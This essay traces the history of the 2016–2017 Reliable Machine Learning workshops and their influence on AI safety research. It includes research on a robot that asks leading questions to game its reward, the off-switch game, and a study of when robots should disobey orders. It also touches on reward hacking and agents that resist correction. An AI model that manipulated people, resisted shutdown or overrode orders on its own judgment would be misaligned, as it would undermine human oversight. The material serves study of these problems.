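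An invented example shows where the incentive comes from. A household robot does not know whether its owner wants the floor polished, which can earn it 10 points, or the attic sorted, which can earn it only 2. If it asks a neutral question, each answer is equally likely and it can expect 6 points. If it asks a leading question that always gets the answer "polish", it can expect 10. A robot that maximises its expected score will ask the leading question, although it learns nothing about what the owner wants. Learning more accurately from answers would not fix this, because the robot has influenced the answer.

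The poster by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell addressed the opposite worry, that designers might make a robot too compliant. It examined harmful effects of rewarding compliance in the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model in which a robot can let a person switch it off or stop them from doing so. The following May, the three of them and Dragan developed the theme in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). Their example is a self-driving car that should give way when its owner takes over in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

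In their model, a person knows what they want and gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person sometimes makes mistakes, but bad mistakes are less likely than small ones. The chance of an order is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is how good the order is for the person and β measures how erratic they are. If there are two possible orders, worth 4 and 0, and β is 2, as in most of the paper's experiments, the person gives the better order about 88% of the time. A robot that always obeys then gets an average of 3.52. A robot that has worked out what the person wants gets 4, but it has to disobey about 12% of the time.

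Milli and colleagues proved that, in their model, a robot that forms the best possible estimate of the person's preferences and acts on it never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it should obey every order only if the person never errs. Full obedience therefore loses some of the value the robot could provide, and in the long run the loss is larger when the person is more erratic.

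The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right, and the second half of the paper examines what happens when it is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model lacked some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For instance, someone might order a slow route because a passenger feels sick, and a car whose model includes only time and fuel would treat the order as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

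Milli and colleagues found a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. Their robot assumes the person has whichever preferences make the person's orders most likely. After a single order, it should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of preferences will usually make the order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action itself, reasoning from that order alone. If the rate is well below 100%, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. This is an attractive answer to the organisers' question, in their calls, of how a system can detect that its model is misspecified. But the method has been shown to work only with simulated people, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not make mistakes in the simple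 way the formula assumes. They advised aiming eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and erring towards obedience until then.

Researchers are still building tests around this open question. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites the 2017 paper and presents a benchmark for robots that refuse orders on ethical grounds.

### Sydney: failures at Netflix

The organisers in Sydney, who included Milli and Hadfield-Menell, asked in their call what happens to a system's guarantees if the people using it are "suboptimal or even adversarial". The number of papers that addressed this question is unknown because ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists talks and times for several other workshops but no speakers or papers for this one, and no reliable list has turned up elsewhere. Tony Jebara and Justin Basilico of Netflix reportedly gave a talk at the workshop. Jebara was Netflix's director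 of machine learning and the general chair of that year's ICML.

A separate talk by Jebara gives a good idea of what reliability meant at Netflix. The company chooses which picture to show each viewer for a film or series, and its system had to handle more than 20 million of these requests a second. The system uses contextual bandits, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program uses data about the viewer to pick an option, measures the result and adjusts. It began as a prototype, and to make it dependable, engineers had to add monitoring, alerts, checks on new models, regular retraining and a way to detect stale models.

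At that scale, a fault that affects one request in a million happens 20 times a second, so no person can look at each case. But each failure does little harm, because a viewer only sees a less appealing picture and engineers can go back to an older model. They can also learn from large numbers of ordinary failures, which a car maker cannot do with fatal crashes. Lipton's agents and the Netflix system share a difficulty because both learn from data that depends on their own choices. If the Netflix system stops showing a picture, it gets no more data on whether viewers would now like it. Showing the picture occasionally solves this, but an agent that has learned to avoid a cliff cannot safely go over the edge again to relearn the danger.

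Monitoring also works differently in the two settings. When a model goes stale, a number engineers already watch, such as how often people play what they see, usually falls. An alert on falling scores would miss both the robot that asks leading questions and an agent that had found one of the reward hacks raised in the Sydney call, because both would score well on their own measures.

The day before the reliability workshop, Jebara spoke at a workshop on interpretability that Weller had helped organise. According to the abstract in ICML's programme, Jebara warned that a model can predict very well from observational data, then lose its accuracy when somebody acts to change its inputs. Netflix was using causal methods for this reason in its messaging, marketing and promotion of its own productions. The hospital's drug records presented the same problem, which the New York participants had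 discussed a year earlier.

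## Did the workshops help to make safety part of mainstream machine learning?

The workshops probably helped a little, mostly by giving a small group of researchers a regular place to meet others in the field. It is hard to show that they did more. Nearly everyone who praised them at the time had organised or funded them, or was an interested member of the same circle, and safety research grew fastest years later, when there were bigger reasons for it to grow.

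### The workshop and the paper

The New York workshop was planned months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, so it is unlikely to have grown out of the paper, which became much better known than the workshops. ICML wanted workshop proposals by 12 February 2016 and asked for a topic, expected outcomes and invited speakers, so the organisers must have had a plan by then. Steinhardt sent out the call for papers on 5 April, with a deadline of 1 May. He uploaded *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, on 21 June, two days before the workshop met.

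There is no sign that the workshop produced the paper either. Both came from the same circle of researchers. Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor, an organiser in New York, Hadfield-Menell, who helped run the next two workshops, and Goodfellow, who spoke in Barcelona. They also thank Krakovna for detailed feedback. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much credit each deserves. A student who took up distribution shift in 2017 might have read the paper, gone to a workshop, or had Liang as a supervisor.

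*Concrete Problems* is more likely to have had a large effect than the workshops, because anyone could read it at any time. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of the field's research, used it as one of 11 highly influential papers from which to trace others.

### What people said at the time

CSER, the Cambridge centre that co-sponsored the Barcelona workshop, gives the workshops the most credit. It writes that they "embed safety in the wider field", and that the Barcelona workshop featured 29 AI safety papers and encouraged leading researchers to publish on the subject. As a sponsor, CSER has a reason to judge the workshops favourably. Its figure of 29 also relies on a broad definition of safety, since it presumably covers every accepted paper, including Suciu's on software bugs. Krakovna listed three of the workshop's papers as highlights for long-term safety.

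Krakovna's own remark is more useful because it compares the workshop with other events at the same conference. A symposium on law and a workshop on interpretability had dealt with near-term safety, while the reliability workshop "also covered long-term problems". That supports the claim that the organisers had brought something unusual to NIPS, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their research because of the workshop. Krakovna hoped for more varied safety work the following year.

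Kumar's profiles of Dietterich and Liang, published on the same day, use exactly the same words to report each man's view that a research community was "coalescing nicely". Perhaps the two organisers wrote a joint report, or one copied from the other. Either way, the two statements count as one opinion.

Later writers tend to trace the field's origins to other sources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines four ways its ideas developed and spread: online communities, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It does not list workshops at academic conferences, although these do produce papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something as bad) built their own intellectual ecosystem instead of working through academia. If so, the workshops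 were an exception to this trend.

### What the counts can show

Several groups' estimates of the growth in safety research differ widely. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks technology research, counts about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022. Output grew by 315% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially large increase in 2023.

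*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers only papers accepted at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, a third large machine learning conference. It finds that the yearly number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, and their share of all papers more than 25-fold. But that growth started from only 9 safety papers among the 2,701 accepted in 2019. By CSER's count, a single workshop in Barcelona had featured three times as many safety papers in 2016.

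Most of this gap comes from differing definitions. ETO includes work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning, while CSER seems to have included whatever the workshop accepted. Getting a paper into a workshop is also much easier than getting one into a main conference. Depending on the figure used, one could argue that safety was already mainstream by 2019 or that it barely existed.

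In the conference count, the number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022 and 101 in 2023, then jumped to 370 in 2024. The jump came seven years after the Sydney workshop and soon after chatbots such as ChatGPT had reached a mass audience, so the chatbots are a far more plausible cause than the workshops. The workshops could have contributed to the slower growth before 2024, but none of these counts tracks the people who attended, so we can't isolate the workshops' effect. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also find growth since 2016, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning.

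Surveys suggest that attitudes were changing too. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The later survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. That definition is close to the workshops' subject, but the 2016 survey used a different one, which may explain some of the increase.

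Steinhardt's later work suggests that acceptance was limited. In 2021 Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks and two others published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda written for academics. Hendrycks later explained that many of these readers would not have welcomed a paper that openly discussed existential risk. So by 2021 researchers could discuss safety as reliability without controversy, but it was harder to discuss existential risk, the concern that had brought MIRI to New York.

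### Would it have happened anyway?

Some of this work would certainly have happened without the workshops. Nine years before the Barcelona workshop, NeurIPS hosted one on attackers who manipulate training data, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*. One of its aims was to start a dialogue between security and machine learning researchers. Companies also had commercial reasons to want models that keep working after release.

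Andrew Critch, one of the New York organisers, later made this argument at length and went further. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated ten research areas by how much new work in them would help prevent AI from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. He also rated how neglected each area was and forecast how neglected it would be in 2030. He calls the scores, all out of ten, "entirely subjective".

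| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with many agents | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of decision-making) | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 2 |
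| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Robustness and preference learning, the two areas Critch scored lowest for helpfulness, were both on the workshops' agenda. Critch gives two reasons for the low robustness score: progress will mostly help companies release more AI products sooner, and researchers in the area seldom think hard about society, so they tend not to see how their technology will affect it. Critch thought robustness would never lack attention because companies need it, though safety researchers had helped make it less neglected in reinforcement learning.

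Critch thought that alignment research in general, meaning work on getting an AI system to do what a person wants, was unhelpful for much the same reasons, so this isn't an argument for the kind of work MIRI was doing. Critch expected the worst dangers to come from many systems and institutions interacting. The one paper Critch recommends under robustness for its value to existential safety is a 2018 paper by Dietterich, a fellow New York organiser, on robust AI and robust human organisations. It had eight citations at the time.

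Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, questioned the first reason in the comments. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, in which case research only brings the release date forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed.

The effect of reliability research can depend on how a company decides when to release a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores 50 for reliability and 50 for speed, and that each year reliability rises by 5 and speed by 10. A company that waits for a reliability of 65 releases the system after three years, when its speed is 80. A company that waits for the two scores to total 145 releases it at the same time. Now suppose that new research adds 15 points of reliability at the start. The first company releases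 the system immediately, with the same reliability of 65. The second releases it after two years, with a reliability of 75 and a speed of 70, so its customers get a safer product a year earlier.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that one can roughly treat it as the only factor. That now looks doubtful. Companies have released chatbots that confidently make things up, because people still find them useful, which is closer to Christiano's picture. But the second company in the example still releases its system a year sooner, so Christiano's point weakens Critch's objection without removing it. Someone who thinks society badly needs the extra year could still side with Critch.

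They also disagreed about where the danger comes from. Christiano describes the basic goal of robustness research as ensuring that a system keeps a property that developers can test only during training. If most harm comes from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad had they seen it in training, robustness is a large part of the problem. Critch saw the area's value as mainly educational, because it teaches people to ask how an operation that was safe the first 1,000 times, in a controlled setting, could be safe 1,000,000 times as the setting changes.

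That is nearly the question the workshops began with, and simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to answer. A thousand trials without a failure rule out, with about 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.3%. Even if conditions never changed, a rate just below that would still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million uses. Critch calculates that each use must be about 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance of a million uses without a failure.

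### The case for funding it anyway

Open Philanthropy, which had helped to sponsor the Barcelona workshop, had already acted on the opposite view. In May 2017 it recommended a grant of $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students, following a planning grant of $25,000 in March. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists four possible topics: resistance to attacks, checking that software implements a model correctly, getting models to indicate when their outputs are uncertain, and giving systems instructions in ordinary language. The workshops had covered the first and third.

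Liang expected to make progress that experiments could verify, and thought the general principles were reasonably likely to apply to catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy accepted that this wider application would be much harder to evaluate. Liang also thought the work would clarify how existing reliability research relates to those risks, which could bring more and better researchers to them. Attracting researchers is probably the best argument for the workshops too. It requires only that some of the people who write robustness papers move on to problems that matter more, even if not every paper reduces the risk of catastrophe.

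Open Philanthropy, the funder, said openly that it disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most important. Its two technical advisers also disagreed with Liang and with each other about parts of the proposal. It attributed these disagreements largely to differing intuitions, and noted that Liang had once persuaded its programme officer, Daniel Dewey, that a line of research was useful after Dewey had doubted it. It therefore left the agenda open and planned to keep discussing it. It also planned to judge the grant partly by how well it brought students into the field. Critch could fairly reply that none of this shows the research itself lowers the risk. Open Philanthropy also does not cite the workshops as a reason for the grant.

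Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reject the premise, shared by Critch and the funder, that safety work should be judged by its bearing on extreme risk. They selected 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from 2,666 returned by a search and 117 found by following references. The largest group dealt with corrupted data and unusual inputs. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, such as agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. In their view, defining the field by existential risk shuts out researchers who approach safety from other angles, misleads the public and turns people who doubt the risk against safety measures.

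Their evidence shows that a lot of research fits a broad definition of safety, but it is weaker on which kind is most common. They searched for papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. They acknowledge leaving out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the work on extreme risks appears. Their search ended in November 2023, just before the steepest growth. They also say that existential risk still deserves serious study.

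The workshops look better by this broad standard than by Critch's. They treated a car driving in fog and an agent that manipulates its owner as related problems, which is roughly what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want the field to do. Whether that was wise depends on how much solutions to one problem help with the other, which paper counts don't measure.

### What came after Sydney

At the next NIPS, in December 2017, the series' two main strands each had a one-day workshop under a new name. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, the programme for 8 December, lists Steinhardt and Liang among six organisers. The next day's workshop, described in NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, had Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud among its five organisers. Four of the five people who had run the Barcelona workshop helped to organise at least one of the two.

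The alignment workshop is the best candidate for a direct successor. Its abstract lists robustness to "distributional shift, model misspecification, or adversarial data", almost the same list as in the official Sydney abstract a few months earlier. But value alignment, which had been one question far down the Sydney call, was now the subject of the whole day. The organisers still kept some of the earlier mix of topics, including Goodfellow's talk *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, which would have suited either workshop.

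Open Philanthropy gave the security workshop $6,771 under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Two of the workshop's organisers, Steinhardt and Nicolas Papernot, ran a similar event with three new colleagues in 2018, according to NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*. Security was perhaps the easiest strand to continue, since its researchers had their own community and did not need to agree about superintelligence.

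By 2019 the links to the reliability workshops were less direct. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop that Krakovna co-organised to bring near-term and long-term safety researchers together, much as the reliability workshops had done. Hadfield-Menell and Goodfellow gave invited talks, and about 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were about adversarial examples and only 5 about long-term safety. Since the organisers had deliberately tried to include both groups, it is a fair guess that long-term safety was also a small part of the 2016 workshops.

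One of those five papers showed how the two sides' work could connect. David Krueger, who had co-organised the 2017 alignment workshop, and colleagues considered a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot could make its task easier by waking the owner early, and it would then be causing distribution shift on purpose. The panellists found another connection, that an agent gaming its reward is in effect finding an adversarial example for the reward function. But they also heard a warning that solutions to near-term problems may not be general enough to help with value alignment.

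In June 2019, ICML hosted a workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning. Dietterich was an invited speaker, and the workshop covered unfamiliar inputs, distribution shift and calibration, as the reliability workshops had. Apart from Dietterich, the only connection is the similarity in topics. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards, which fits Critch's view that companies would support this research without encouragement from people worried about extinction.

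*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a widely used set of tests for distribution shift, seems closer to the series because of its name and because Liang is its last author. It contains ten datasets in which conditions change as they do in practice, for example between hospitals or wildlife cameras. One model that identifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa. Existing methods for handling such shifts did not close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

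For some of the datasets, Koh and colleagues score a model by its worst region or group, an idea close to the minimax training in Liang's 2015 grant. But this continuity is within Liang's own research, and Koh and colleagues trace the problem to work from 2006 and 2009. They chose only shifts that reduce accuracy and that researchers have some hope of handling, since no model can cope with arbitrary change. That goal is more modest than the "zero distributional overlap" of the New York call, and probably more useful for measuring progress.

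By the mid-2020s, safety events at ICML no longer depended on the people who had started the series. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* records a grant of $12,545 for a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance, again from Open Philanthropy's programme on advanced AI. For a 2026 workshop on how AI agents fail, FMAI workshop's *Invited Speakers* (2026) lists eleven people, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now works on AI safety. The list includes Bo Li, who co-organised the 2017 security workshop, but none of the nine organisers of the Reliable Machine Learning workshops. This could mean that safety research had spread beyond its founders, or that people outside the series had also helped to found it.

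Some of the activity now takes place outside the conference itself. On 6 July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, brought nearly 200 people from companies, universities and governments to a separate alignment workshop alongside ICML in Seoul. In its report, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI calls reliability "the underserved frontier", using the word to mean making AI systems safe and being able to prove it. Critch had expected robustness to be almost fully looked after by 2030. FAR.AI has an interest in describing reliability as underserved, but it is referring to a much harder problem than making a classifier work in fog.
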